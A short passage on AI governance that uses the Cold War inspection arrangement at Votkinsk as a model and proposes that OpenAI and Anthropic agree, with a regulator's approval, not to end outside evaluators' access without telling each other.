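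METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold suggests that METR does not simply approve whatever it sees. But a company can still end an evaluator's access if the evaluator becomes inconvenient. Soviet officials could not expel the American inspectors from Votkinsk without openly breaking a treaty and freeing the United States to expel Soviet inspectors from Utah. Even if their chief executives thought little of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic could copy part of that arrangement by agreeing, with a regulator's approval, that neither would end its evaluators' access without telling the other.
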